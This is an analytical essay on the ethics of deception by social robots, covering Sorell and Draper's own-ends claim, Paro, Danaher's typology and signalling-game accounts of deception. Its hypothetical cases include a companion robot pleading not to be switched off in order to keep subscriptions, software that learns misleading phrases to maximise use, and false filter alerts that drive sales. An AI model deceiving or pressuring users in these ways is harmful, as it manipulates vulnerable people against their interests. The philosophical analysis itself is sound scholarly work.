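# Whether deception by robots is wrong because the deceiver manipulates people for its own ends

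## The claim and where it comes from

A social robot has a body and is designed to interact with people socially. Some resemble animals, others have a simple face and a voice, and many behave as if they had feelings. Someone who takes that behaviour at face value may form a false belief. Writers on robot ethics have argued since at least 2002 about whether this is deception and, when it is, what makes it wrong. One answer is that the deception is wrong only when whoever is behind it wants to get something out of the person deceived. This claim comes from *Second thoughts about privacy, safety and deception* (2017), an article by the philosopher Tom Sorell and the medical ethicist Heather Draper.

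The article was a response to a set of rules that Sorell had helped to write. In September 2010 two British research councils, one for engineering and physical sciences and one for arts and humanities, held a retreat on robotics for people from technology, industry, the arts, law and social science. The group drew up five Principles of Robotics, which went online in 2011. Boden, Bryson and colleagues formally published them, with only minor corrections, in *Principles of robotics* (2017). The rules are for people who design, sell and use robots. The drafters regarded robots as tools and held that a human is always responsible for what a robot does.

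The fourth principle has two wordings. In the semi-legal one, robots "should not be designed in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users", and their machine nature should be transparent. The wording for general readers leaves out transparency and rules out only exploiting vulnerable users through "the illusion of emotions and intent". The difference matters because one can read the semi-legal version as requiring openness even when nobody is being exploited.

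The drafters had a particular abuse in mind. A robot toy may give pleasure, comfort and a form of companionship to people who cannot look after a pet, but once the owner has grown attached to it, the manufacturer could claim that the robot has needs or desires, and so charge the owner or the family more money. Boden and colleagues thought it permissible, and sometimes desirable, for a robot to give an impression of real intelligence, provided that anyone who owns it or deals with it can find out what it really is. They called this lifting the curtain, after *The Wizard of Oz*, and suggested bar-codes or a public register as possible ways to do it. They also admitted that this rule had been the hardest to word.

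### Paro

Sorell and Draper were sceptical about how the fourth principle applies in practice, and their test case is Paro, a robot seal that care homes use with older people, including people with dementia. Their earlier article, *Robot carers, ethics, and older people* (2014), describes a small fur-covered machine that moves its tail and opens and closes its eyes when somebody pets it. It reacts to blows as well as stroking, learns which actions its user likes, responds to the tone and direction of a voice, and is more or less active depending on the time of day. Tampere University's *Emotional wellbeing sealed with deception*, whose writer has met Paro's inventor, Shibata, describes a sudden toss of the robot's head that was as startling as an unfamiliar animal's, and attributes part of Paro's charm to that unpredictability.

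In *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) describe and disagree with Sorell and Draper's view that the robot seal Paro does not deceive the people who stroke it. On this view, deception requires "the intentional creation of false beliefs", and Paro can comfort people without anybody intending to make them believe it is a real seal.

In their 2014 article, Sorell and Draper say that a thing has "presence" when being near it stops a person from feeling alone. A child alone with a bed will probably feel alone, but a familiar cuddly toy will probably take that feeling away, even if years of handling have reduced the toy to a lump of cloth. If Paro comforts people in the same way, the comfort need not depend on a mistake.

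Sharkey and Sharkey accept that Paro's makers meant only to produce a therapeutic object that would remind people of a pet. They still call the illusion of a feeling creature a deception, since in their view a false belief is enough, even if no one intended it. The evidence on what users actually believe is unsettled, so the defence of Paro rests on what its makers intended. Wang, Perugia and colleagues (2025), in *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia*, reviewed 26 empirical studies and concluded that existing definitions of robotic deception make it difficult to tell when or how much deception occurs.

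As Sharkey and Sharkey read them, Sorell and Draper also hold that a design deceives only if it misleads people into thinking that the robot is a real human or animal, which seldom happens except in very brief or restricted encounters. In *Vulnerable users* (2017), another response to the fourth principle, Collins similarly argued that the developers of animal-like robots do not intend to convince anyone that the robots are alive.

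Such a demanding definition of deception would exclude the abuse that worried the drafters of the principle. An owner who pays extra because her robot "needs" something may know that it is a machine but wrongly believe that it has needs. Sorell and Draper's view about when deception is wrong does not depend on this definition, and it applies to many more cases if causing a false belief about a robot's feelings is enough to count as deception.

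### The own-ends claim

The own-ends claim, as Sharkey and Sharkey report it, is that deception by a robot is wrong only when the deceiver means to get the deceived person to do something that serves the deceiver's interests. They are critics of the claim, and the wording is theirs. They would judge deception by its effects instead. In their account of the claim, the deceiver must also have "malign, or at least self-serving, intentions", which is a looser condition. A man who uses a robot to frighten a neighbour out of spite has a malign intention, but he gains nothing from what the neighbour then does, unless his own satisfaction counts as a gain.

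Three conditions are packed into the claim, and a deceiver has to meet all of them before the deception can be wrong.

- **An intended false belief.** Somebody means another person to believe something untrue. A belief that arises by accident, or through the other person's own fancy, does not qualify.
- **The steering of conduct.** The deceiver wants the belief to change what the person does. Suppose a robot tells its owner that it enjoyed the afternoon, and the only purpose is that she should go to bed content. Nobody is after any action of hers, so this condition fails.
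- **The deceiver's own interests.** The conduct has to benefit the deceiver. It is not enough that somebody benefits.

A case in the 2014 article separates the last two conditions. Care-O-bot is a humanoid home helper that a European project was adapting for isolated older people. Some of the project's engineers gave it a schematic face on a tablet, which could show "displeasure" when the user became impatient or over-insistent. They wanted to maintain the social skills of people who might otherwise deal mainly with a machine. The face steers conduct by displaying a feeling that the robot presumably does not have, but it is meant to benefit the user. Sorell and Draper thought that such a feature might do older people good even if they didn't like it much. They did not discuss it as deception, but their tolerance of it fits the own-ends claim. It fits less well with the rest of the article,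 which puts the user's autonomy above other values in the design of care robots, normally even above safety.

The words "only when" make self-serving intent *necessary* for wrongness, so on this claim a deceiver without that intent does nothing wrong by deceiving. A single case of wrongful deception by someone with no such intent would refute the claim. Read strictly, the claim implies only that deception isn't wrong when at least one of the three conditions is unmet. It leaves open whether deception that meets all three is wrong.

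To show that they acted wrongly, one needs a different thesis, that self-serving intent is *sufficient* for wrongness. The fourth principle comes close to this when it forbids deceptive design that exploits vulnerable people. The own-ends claim instead makes such intent necessary, so that deception is wrong only if the deceiver is exploiting somebody. Sufficiency looks too strong as a general thesis about deception. A poker player who bluffs intends her opponent to form a false belief and fold because of it, so that she wins the money. Few people think she has wronged him, presumably because he agreed to play a game in which people bluff. Anyone who wants to keep the sufficiency thesis has to add a condition about consent, or about vulnerability, as the fourth principle does.

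A more modest thesis is that self-serving intent makes a wrong *worse*. One can accept this and reject the other two theses, much as a court may give a heavier sentence to someone who killed for money while still treating other killings as crimes. This thesis is also the hardest of the three to refute with a counterexample, and testing it means comparing deceptions that differ only in motive. Sharkey and Sharkey attribute only the claim of necessity to Sorell and Draper.

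### Lying, deception and manipulation

The philosopher Sissela Bok, whom Sharkey and Sharkey cite, defines a lie as an intentionally deceptive message that somebody states. Deception is causing someone to hold a false belief, by words or by anything else, so Paro's tail could in principle deceive even though it could not lie. Deception also implies success, as another philosopher, Thomas Carson, points out, so a lie that nobody believes has not deceived anyone.

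Whether deception must also be intended is in dispute. Carson's rough definition includes intention, but Bok's account does not. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026) count humanlike design as deception once it extends to a pretence of agency or selfhood, whether or not the designer intended to deceive. If the own-ends claim is right, causing a false belief that nobody intended is not wrongful deception on either view. The dispute mainly affects the reason, which is either that no deception took place or that the deception was not wrong.

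Manipulation is influence that uses neither force nor honest reasons, and most people find it morally suspect. Its definition is disputed. Santa Clara University's *Older adults, carebots and deceit* defines it as change "by artful or unfair means". If unfairness is part of the word's meaning, manipulating people is obviously wrong, and an own-ends claim that relied on the word would owe much of its plausibility to the definition. "Steering" is the safer term for the second condition, since a person can steer another fairly or unfairly.

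All these definitions assume a deceiver with beliefs and intentions, which is awkward when it is disputed whether robots have any. In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher starts with the signal instead. He says a robot deceives when it uses a signal in a way that violates the expectations people normally attach to such signals, and when doing so serves an ulterior end, meaning a goal other than informing the hearer. The end may be the robot's own or a third party's, such as the manufacturer's, and it may be benevolent. This condition is therefore easier to meet than the own-ends claim's condition about interests. Danaher uses it to decide what counts as deception and leaves the question of wrongness for later.

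Danaher then sorts robot deception by what the misleading signal is about:

- *External state deception* concerns the world outside the robot. A medical diagnostics robot gives a patient a false impression of her health, to tempt her into treatment she does not need.
- *Superficial state deception* suggests a capacity or inner state that the robot lacks. A robot with no feelings cries, or expresses concern for its user.
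- *Hidden state deception* conceals a capacity or inner state that the robot has. A robot turns its eyes away from someone while a concealed camera goes on recording.

The robot with the camera causes trouble for the own-ends claim. A company that uses such a robot to spy on customers for marketing is clearly deceiving them for its own ends, yet it wants them to carry on as they would if nobody were watching, rather than do anything new. A defender of the claim must say that keeping people's behavior unchanged counts as steering them. This seems a fair reading, since the customers would probably behave differently if they knew about the camera.

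The argument about companion robots is mostly about superficial state deception, which Danaher doubts is usually deception at all. He argues that outward behaviour is the best evidence anyone has of what another being feels, so if a robot behaves consistently and completely as a friend would, people are entitled to treat the friendship as genuine. The robot's signals are not false just because they come from a robot, but they become deceptive when they clash with other things it does. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), which applies Danaher's scheme to a robot used with autistic children, treats this form as more worrying because over many sessions a child may come to believe in a social relationship that the robot cannot form.

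### One sentence, four origins

Suppose that a companion robot tells its owner, an elderly woman who lives alone, "I'll be sad if you switch me off." She believes it and leaves the robot on. The robot has no capacity for sadness, and nothing else in its behaviour suggests that it does, so this is superficial state deception, if it is deception at all. The robot could have come to say this in different ways, with its words, her belief and her response the same in each case.

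In **version A**, the maker wrote it to get subscriptions renewed. An owner who thinks the robot would be sad is less likely to let it shut off at the end of the year. The maker intends the false belief, wants it to affect what she does, and takes the money, so all three conditions hold. The maker therefore has no excuse under the own-ends claim, and if self-serving intent is also sufficient for wrongness, the deception is wrong. This is very close to the abuse that the fourth principle's drafters described.

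In **version B**, a carer set the robot to say the line in the evening because the owner tends to go to bed before her last pills are due, and the carer wants her to stay up and take them. The carer creates the false belief and steers the owner as deliberately as the maker does in version A, but the benefit goes to the owner. On the own-ends claim, the carer does nothing wrong. This verdict assumes that the carer acts only for the owner's benefit. If the carer also wants to avoid a second visit, some of the benefit goes to the deceiver, and the claim as it stands has no rule for mixed motives.

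Nobody chose the line in **version C**. The robot's software is set up to maximise use, so it tries out different phrases and keeps those, like this one, after which owners leave the robot on for longest. The company picked the target and profits from the result, but no one there wrote the sentence or has even read it. Since no person intended the owner to believe anything false, the first condition is not met. Under the own-ends claim, there is therefore no wrongful deception, even though the owner's behaviour and the company's income may be just what they were in version A. The software does not clearly qualify as the deceiver either. Danaher allows that even a simple algorithm has an output which it "aims" to produce, but aiming at longer use is not the same as intending a false belief, and it is hard to see what interests of its own the software would be serving.

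In **version D**, a scriptwriter included the line as a joke, but the owner came to believe it. The writer didn't intend to create a false belief or change anyone's behavior, so under the own-ends claim, neither the writer nor the company is guilty of wrongful deception. On Sorell and Draper's definition, there was no deception at all. The company profits from the joke, but the owner's mistake was not part of its plan. A defender of the claim could still accuse the company of carelessness towards a lonely customer, but not of deceiving her. If the company later learns that some owners believe the line and keeps it unchanged because those owners renew, version D becomes version A.

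## Whether deception must be intended

Under the own-ends claim, versions C and D of the robot's "I'll be sad if you switch me off" are not wrongful deception, mainly because nobody meant the owner to believe it. In version C, software arrived at the sentence by trial and error, and in version D, a scriptwriter added it as a joke. The strength of this excuse depends partly on what deception is, which philosophers disagreed about long before companion robots existed.

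### What the definitions require

The Oxford English Dictionary defines deceiving as causing someone to believe what is false. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, James Edwin Mahon explains why many philosophers find this too broad. By that definition, a white object that looks red in a certain light would count as a deceiver. So would Steffi, who tells Paul about Friday's talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis.

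On the traditional definition, to deceive someone is to *intentionally* cause her to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Carson has a version on which the deceiver need not believe that what he conveys is false, but only lack the belief that it is true. If Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe and persuades Gertrude that it is, then on this version he deceives her if the bridge turns out to be dangerous. A robot's manufacturer could be in Michael's position, with no view on whether its product feels anything. The manufacturer could then deceive people about the robot's feelings on Carson's definition, but not on the traditional one.

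Mahon's own definition adds that the deceiver must cause the belief by producing evidence. Someone who writes a bogus book about English vampires deceives Ben if he reads and believes it, but someone who makes him believe in them by operating on his brain does not. The robot's sentence meets this condition, since the owner treats it as evidence of how the robot will feel.

Chisholm and Feehan called their 1977 article *The intent to deceive*, but their definition does not require intent. They count eight ways of deceiving: a person can cause someone to acquire a false belief, keep a false belief, lose a true belief or fail to acquire a true belief, or can allow any of these to happen, as parents do when they don't correct a child's belief in Santa Claus. Mahon doubts that the cases about true beliefs belong on the list, because keeping someone ignorant is different from making her mistaken.

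Philosophers who require intention want to separate deception from accidents and honest mistakes. Carson uses "mislead" for causing a false belief, intentionally or not, and "deceive" only for doing so intentionally. Part of the dispute is therefore about words, since Carson could agree with Chisholm and Feehan about everything that happened between Steffi and Paul and still not call it deception. But this distinction does little to defend the company in version D, because even if the joke only misled the owner, misleading her may still have been wrong.

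### Dolls, butterflies and honest mistakes

Sharkey and Sharkey reject the idea that deception must be intended, and ask the reader to consider it from the perspective of the person deceived. One of their examples is doll therapy. Care staff give ordinary baby dolls to people with dementia to bring back memories of looking after a child and to give them something to talk about. Toymakers designed these dolls for children, yet many of the people who receive them come to believe they are holding a real baby. They try to feed it, and will even give up their own bed so it can sleep.

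Sharkey and Sharkey also draw on Bok. A woman who passes on false information because she is misinformed, tired or even delusional has not lied, but in Bok's view a deception may still have taken place. Their examples of deception without intent include animals. The viceroy butterfly is good to eat but has the markings of the monarch, which birds recognise as inedible. Black peppered moths are harder for predators to see in polluted areas, where they came to outnumber speckled ones.

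The dolls are the weakest of these examples. The philosopher Alfred Mele made a similar argument about having told his son, sincerely but wrongly, that the son's keys were on the desk. Because people say "unless I am deceived" when they mean "unless I am mistaken", Mele concluded that he had deceived his son without intending to. Krstić (2023), in *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception*, objects that a person can be mistaken without anyone having deceived him. Likewise, the woman with the doll is mistaken, but it is a stretch to say that the toymaker deceived her. A carer who plays along with her may be deceiving her, but the carer knows what she believes, so this is not a clear case of deception without intention.

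The butterfly is a better example. It has those markings because they mislead birds, which ate more of the viceroys that looked less like monarchs. Sharkey and Sharkey quote a definition from work on the evolution of deception, "a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator". This fits the butterfly but not the dolls, since the toymaker gains nothing from an old woman's belief that she is holding a baby. A definition that covers the dolls has to drop the benefit, and it is then hard to exclude Steffi and the white object. So the animals show that deception doesn't require intention, but they don't show that a false belief is enough.

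### Foreseeing a false belief without intending it

Robot designers can usually consider what users will believe, and often they know. In *Robot Lies in Health Care*, Matthias (2015) discusses users who know little about robotics and misunderstand what a robot can do, sometimes so badly that one might accuse the manufacturer of deceiving them. According to Sharkey and Sharkey, he argues that a machine that says "I love you" necessarily deceives, because it lacks the corresponding mental state, but that the deception can be "foreseen but not intended".

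People intend their goals and the means they use to reach them. They can expect other effects without intending them, as a surgeon expects an operation to leave a scar. A rough test of whether an effect is intended is whether the plan would have failed without it. The operation would be just as successful without a scar, so the surgeon does not intend the scar.

In version A the maker needs the owner to believe that the robot will be sad, because otherwise the sentence gives her no reason to renew. The maker uses the false belief as a means, so he intends it. In version D the joke would be just as good if nobody believed it. A toy that says "I love you" to a child is harder to classify. If the child enjoys it the way she enjoys a talking bear in a film, any false belief is a side effect. If she is delighted because she thinks the toy loves her, and the maker is counting on that delight, then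 he intends the belief, even if he would call his aim entertainment.

In *Are emotional robots deceptive?*, the philosopher of technology Coeckelbergh defends designers by arguing that robots cannot intend to deceive, since intention requires consciousness, and that designers aim at natural communication with the user rather than at deceiving anyone. The defence works if natural communication does not depend on a false belief. As Danaher describes their view, Damiano and Dumouchel think it does not, because a robot's humanlike cues set off emotional reactions before the user has formed any theory about what the robot feels. This is plausible for a smile or a whimper, but less so for "I'll be sad if you switch me off", which gives the owner a reason to act that has little force unless the owner at least half believes it.

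A maker that foresees deception but does not intend it can therefore fall outside the first condition of the own-ends claim, though the distinction is less useful as an excuse. Krstić discusses oblique intention, which covers effects that an agent expects and is prepared to accept. A man who blows up a bus to kill his wife does not aim at the other passengers' deaths, but he is just as responsible for them. If oblique intention is enough for the first condition, a company meets that condition once it knows that owners will believe the line and accepts this.

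Sharkey and Sharkey go further and hold developers, programmers and sellers partly responsible for a harmful deception that they *should* have foreseen, whether or not they did. This negligence standard is broader than even oblique intention, because a person cannot accept an effect that never occurred to them. The scriptwriter in version D may fail to meet it, because anyone who writes lines for a robot that will live with lonely old people should consider that some of them will take a joke literally.

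### Deception without a mind

Fireflies of the genus *Photuris* eat males of another genus, *Photinus*. When a *Photinus* male flashes, a *Photuris* female may answer with the signal of a *Photinus* female, then eat him when he comes down to mate. Although no firefly has planned this, researchers who study animal signals call it functional deception, which means misleading signalling that exists because it benefits the signaller, whether or not anyone intends it.

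The philosopher Brian Skyrms gave an influential formal account of such cases in 2010, which Fallis and Lewis explain and try to repair in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*. In a two-player game, a sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver who cannot observe the state chooses an action. What each player gets depends on the state and the action. Skyrms calls a signal misleading if, from the receiver's standpoint, it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. He calls it deception when a sender systematically sends such a signal and it benefits "the sender at the expense of the receiver".

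Requiring a benefit to the deceiver rules out accidents, as requiring intention does in the traditional definition. If misleading signals benefit the deceiver, natural selection or learning will reinforce them, so it is no coincidence that the receiver ends up with a wrong idea.

Suppose a household robot has a filter, and at each monthly check there is an even chance that the filter needs replacing. The owner cannot tell by looking. The robot always sends an alert when she needs a new filter, but it also sends one half the time when she does not. In 100 checks there will be about 50 true alerts and 25 false ones. An alert raises the probability that she needs a new filter from 1/2 to 50/75, or 2/3. If there is no alert, she can be sure that she does not need a new filter.

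A filter costs 20, and failing to replace a worn one costs 36. Ignoring an alert would cost her 2/3 × 36 = 24 on average, so she buys when she gets one and doesn't buy otherwise. She buys at 75 out of 100 checks, for an average cost of 15 per check. Honest alerts would reduce this to 10. Without alerts, she would do best never to buy, at an average cost of 1/2 × 36 = 18, since buying every time would cost 20.

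| The robot's policy | Filters sold per 100 checks | Owner's average cost per check |
|---|---|---|
| Honest alerts only | 50 | 10 |
| False alert half the time when no filter is needed | 75 | 15 |
| False alert four times in five when no filter is needed | 90 | 18 |
| No alerts | 0 | 18 |

If the robot sends an alert in a month when the filter is fine, the probability of the true state falls from 1/2 to 1/3, so the alert misleads the owner. Skyrms measures gains and losses against what would have happened if the receiver had known the truth. By that measure the seller gains a sale and the owner loses 20, so the alert is deceptive. Even if the owner knows exactly how often the robot sends false alerts, buying is still her best response.

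Even with the false alerts, the owner is 3 better off per check than she would be with no alerts, so one could describe the robot as an imperfect service rather than a cheat. Martínez makes a similar objection in *Deception as cooperation*, arguing that functional accounts, and Skyrms's in particular, classify some perfectly cooperative signalling as deceptive. But the filter alerts are not perfectly cooperative. Honest alerts would save the owner another 5 per check, money that goes to the seller under the robot's actual policy.

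Fallis and Lewis raise a different objection to how Skyrms measures benefit. They construct a game in which a misleading signal earns the sender 4, which is more than the 0 she would get if the receiver knew the truth but less than the 12 another signal would have earned her. By Skyrms's measure, she benefits from misleading the receiver, although nothing would lead her to keep doing it, so it may have been an accident. The filter alert does not have this problem, because a false alert sells a filter and silence does not. If software adjusted the alerts to whatever sold most, false alerts would become more common until the robot sent them in about four out of five cases where no filter was needed. At that rate the owner pays 18, the same as she would without alerts, and only the seller gains from them. Beyond that rate she would do better to ignore the alerts.

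Fallis and Lewis also think that Skyrms counts too many signals as misleading. Someone who turns over one of three cups and finds no ball will now think the ball is more likely to be under each of the other two, one of which is empty. The probability she gives to a false state has gone up, but she has learned something. Fallis and Lewis ask instead whether the receiver's probabilities have moved further from the truth overall. The two tests give the same result for the filter, where there are only two possible states, but different results for the firefly. Once the males' expectations reflect how common the imitators are, the flash correctly indicates that a female of one kind or the other is nearby, and Fallis and Lewis at first accepted that it no longer deceives anyone. That was an awkward result for the best-known example in the field, and in *Animal deception and the content of signals*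 they replaced their view with an account on which mimicry does mislead.

Skyrms doesn't require deception to be intended, but does require it to benefit the sender. Much of the own-ends claim can therefore hold without a mind behind the deception, because the signal still changes what the owner does and somebody else profits from it. In the filter case the robot sends the signal and the seller gets the money, so one has to treat the two as a unit, much as Skyrms allows for signals that benefit an animal's relatives.

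But for Skyrms, benefit to the deceiver is part of what makes something a deception, whereas in the own-ends claim it is part of what makes a deception *wrong*. In version B, the carer gains nothing by having the robot tell the owner something untrue so that she will stay up for her pills. On Skyrms's definition the carer has not deceived her, which is hard to accept. Fallis and Lewis concede that people sometimes deceive without benefiting, and claim only that the benefit condition fits the vast majority of human cases.

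Krstić avoids this result by defining deception by function instead of benefit. On this account, behaviour is deceptive if its function is to mislead, and its function is the past effect that explains why it has persisted. Deceptive behaviour can persist because it helps the person it misleads. Krstić's best human example comes from Renaissance Venice, where women used an extract of belladonna to enlarge their pupils. Pupils widen when people look at someone who arouses them, so on one explanation the women looked attractive because they seemed aroused. They knew that the drops worked but not why, so they could not have intended to give that false impression.

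AI researchers have also dropped the requirement of intention, and they too disagree about whether the deceiver must benefit. In *AI Deception*, Park and colleagues (2023) count a system as deceptive only if it systematically causes false beliefs as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth, whoever benefits. A 2025 survey with the same main title requires that the receiver's resulting actions benefit the system.

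### Whether a show of feeling is deceptive at all

All these accounts assume that the owner falsely believes the robot is sad. Danaher questions that assumption. His doubts about superficial state deception rest on a theory he calls ethical behaviourism, which holds that people should judge the ethical status of their dealings with a robot by its outward behaviour alone.

Danaher gives two arguments for judging feelings by behaviour. The first is that nobody has direct access to anyone else's feelings. Danaher knows that he loves his partner because he feels it, but she can only go by what he does. The second is that no competing evidence should outweigh behaviour. Some people would say that a dog's whimper expresses a feeling and a robot's does not, because the dog is made of living tissue or has a brain. Danaher replies that some people lack much of the usual brain tissue and behave much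 like everybody else, and nobody discounts their feelings after seeing a scan. Even if such a person turned out to have no brain tissue at all, he thinks it would still be hard to justify treating their behaviour as meaningless.

Danaher's theory is about evidence, and he takes no position on what feelings ultimately are. He also accepts that a robot can give people the wrong impression. Painted eyes, for example, should not convince anyone that a robot can see. A robot's behaviour has to be consistent and rich enough to support the conclusion people draw from it. A robot that declares its affection and then acts against its user's interests may be a false friend, while one that shows only some of the signs of friendship offers an incomplete friendship rather than a fake one.

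Other writers think Danaher is far too lenient about simulated feeling. Sherry Turkle, whom he quotes, holds that "simulated feeling is never feeling". Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026) write in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* that a machine's claim to be a self with emotions is at present "an explicit lie". But they also define deception as a deliberate act, which is hard to reconcile with their view that designers can deceive unintentionally. The public seems divided. AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024) describes a study by Rosero in which participants judged examples of Danaher's three kinds of deception. About half thought the superficial state deception was unjustifiable, and most thought the same of the hidden state deception. Danaher is also more worried about hidden states, but many participants evidently objected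 to the superficial kind, which he usually does not count as deception.

A more serious difficulty is that ethical behaviourism concerns what a person is entitled to believe, and a victim of deception is often entitled to her false belief. On Mahon's definition, deceivers work by supplying evidence. If the robot's behaviour gives the owner excellent grounds for thinking that it will be sad, she may be reasonable to believe it and still have been deceived. Danaher can answer that no inner fact is available to check the behaviour against. That answer is strong when nobody knows why a robot behaves as it does, but much weaker in version A, where the maker knows that an employee wrote the line to sell subscriptions. Danaher's examples of dogs and brains do not show that one should ignore how a sentence got into a robot, which is a different kind of evidence from what the robot is made of.

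### The comparison with a magic show

Another way to defend robots that show feelings is to compare them with stage magicians. In 1993 Bruce Tognazzini, a software designer who had worked for Apple, argued that interface designers could learn from stage magic. Spectators see a magician appear to defy the laws of nature, while the magician knows about the hidden apparatus. Tognazzini thought this was honest as long as magicians did not claim supernatural powers outside the theatre. A computer could likewise play a warm and intelligent character, and people who found out it was only a machine would not feel cheated.

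Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, extends the comparison by describing designers, users and machines as putting on a performance together. He doubts that Tognazzini's division of the show into what really happens and what the audience wrongly sees describes how people experience their devices. On Coeckelbergh's view, the user is a co-performer and shares responsibility for the result, including unplanned effects such as people's attachment to robot vacuum cleaners. He suggests dropping the word "deception" and asking instead whether the performance and its consequences are good for the people involved.

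Sharkey and Sharkey accept the comparison for an audience that knows something about robots and can enjoy working out how the trick is done. They think it is less likely to hold for very young children or for older people with cognitive limitations. The owner in the example is in a similar position because she believes the robot. She does not know she is watching a show, so it would be unfair to hold her responsible for her part in it.

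Coeckelbergh makes concessions that bring him close to his critics. He calls a performance problematic when someone has claimed that the machine really has emotions, and he observes that companies intentionally hide the tricks in the robots they sell. He also asks whether elderly people with limited cognitive abilities should take part in a performance of care by robots. Answering that requires knowing what they believe and who encouraged them to believe it, so the facts that led people to speak of "deception" still matter even if the word is dropped.

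### Versions C and D

In version C, the company neither wrote nor read the sentence, so by Mahon's and Carson's definitions it did not deceive the owner. Oblique intention might change this if managers let the software run knowing that it was likely to find misleading phrases. Chisholm and Feehan would call the case deception, and so would Sharkey and Sharkey, because the owner has acquired a false belief. The case also meets Skyrms's conditions if she loses something, such as the price of a subscription she would otherwise have cancelled.

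For Krstić, the answer depends on why the phrase works. If the software kept it because owners who believe it leave the robot on for longer, the phrase's function is to mislead, and the company is in much the same position as the women with the belladonna. If owners leave the robot on because they find the phrase charming, its function is not to mislead, even if this particular owner believes it. The company could test this by telling some owners that the robot has no feelings. If they left it on just as long as the others did, the false belief would not explain the phrase's success.

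Version D also involves no deception on the intentional definitions, though Chisholm and Feehan and the Sharkeys would again disagree. The functional accounts count version C as deception, but not version D. The joke is not there because it misleads anyone, so the owner's mistake is an accident, like Paul's about the talk on Lewis. It would become deception if the company started using sales data to decide which lines to keep, and the joke survived because some owners believed it.

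In both versions, Danaher would care less about where the sentence came from than about whether the rest of the robot's behaviour fits it. One remark about sadness, with nothing else to support it, is closer to the painted eyes than to a friend, and he would probably say the owner jumped to a conclusion. Coeckelbergh would ask in both versions whether it is good for her to live with a robot that talks like this.

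The own-ends claim treats C and D alike because it depends on what somebody meant to do. A defender could require a misleading function instead of an intended belief and leave the other two conditions mostly unchanged. The revised claim would still excuse the joke but would no longer excuse a company whose software had learned to mislead people for profit.

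## What makes influence manipulative

The second condition of the own-ends claim is that the deceiver wants the false belief to change what the other person does. Changing what people do is often harmless, as when a road sign gets drivers to slow down. Doing it through a false belief seems worse because it looks manipulative, but philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. None of their main accounts implies that a manipulator must seek some gain, so the third condition, which concerns the deceiver's own interests, does not follow from the second.

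A guilt trip can be manipulative even when the person using it gains nothing. Sam has had chest pains for a month. His friend Nora has explained why he should see a doctor, but he hasn't gone. So she reminds him, truthfully, that she sat up with him every night when his father was dying, and asks whether he can't give up one morning for her. Sam feels dreadful and makes the appointment. Nora gets nothing out of it, and privately she thinks those nights have no bearing on his heart. *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, by the philosopher Anne Barnhill, describes a similar case. A stubborn patient won't take his heart medicine until a nurse asks him flirtatiously whether he is going to make her beg. Barnhill counts this as manipulation, even though the medicine is good for him.

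### Hidden influence and bypassed reason

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which a person isn't conscious of and couldn't easily become conscious of. Robert Noggle discusses their view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised March 2026). The definition fits framing well. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if the surgeon mentions a 90% survival rate than a 10% fatality rate, and a patient who hears the first figure probably doesn't realize that the wording affected him.

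The view that manipulation must be hidden doesn't fit nagging and guilt trips, which are obvious. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's *intentions* must be hidden, but a teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) adds the "roach motel", a service so tiresome to cancel that customers give up, often knowing exactly what the company is doing. According to *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024), Susser and colleagues hold that open influence is either coercion or persuasion, perhaps with bad reasons. They would then have to say that Nora persuaded Sam badly. This is consistent, but it excludes much of what people ordinarily call manipulation. Klenk also objects on moral grounds that if manipulation has to be hidden, exposing it ends it, and the work of spotting it falls on the victims.

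Another common idea, that manipulation bypasses reason, covers either too little or too much. If bypassing reason means skipping deliberation altogether, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, hardly any everyday manipulation qualifies. Sam, for example, thinks about what Nora has said, and his guilt is one of the things he weighs. If it means any non-rational influence, then graphic pictures of what happens to people who text while driving would count as manipulative, and so would wearing a smart suit to a job interview.

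Massimo Renzo has a subtler version, on which manipulators use a person's ability to reason to make her respond less well to the reasons she has. This is closer to what happens with the robot that says "I'll be sad if you switch me off." Its owner reasons well from a false belief. She thinks the robot will be sad and doesn't want to make anyone sad, so she leaves it on.

On all these views, the influencer's motive doesn't affect whether the influence is manipulative. A surgeon who quotes the survival rate because she thinks the operation will save the patient hides her influence as much as one who quotes it because she wants the fee.

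### Pressure

A third approach treats manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion. In their 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear that she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that he should take it, but he gives in for the sake of a better relationship with her. The robot's line puts the same kind of pressure on its owner, except that the doctor presumably would be upset. The drug is medically necessary, so one of the earliest philosophical accounts of manipulation already included a case in which the person under pressure benefits.

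Pressure can't explain all manipulation, because Shakespeare's Iago puts little or no pressure on Othello when he tricks him into believing that his wife is unfaithful. Most writers who discuss pressure claim only that it is one kind of manipulation. Barnhill doubts that pressure is always enough to make influence manipulative. In one example, two shoppers grab the same coat at a clearance sale, and one lets go because the other glares and tells her she'll be sorry. Barnhill considers this intimidation, not manipulation.

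One can define manipulation as either trickery or pressure, as Joel Rudinow came close to doing in 1978. This covers more cases than trickery or pressure alone, but it doesn't explain what the two have in common.

### Trickery and mistakes

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each of which has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant to the matter at hand. Desires should match what a person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what is important in it. A person acts manipulatively when he tries to move one of someone's levers away from its ideal setting.

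The theory covers very different cases. Iago works mainly on Othello's beliefs and emotions. In another of Noggle's examples, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and it is Gretel's turn. Hansel sulks so that she will give his wishes more weight than he knows they deserve. By contrast, someone who vividly describes starving children to make a listener feel as sad as the facts warrant is appealing to emotion without manipulating anyone.

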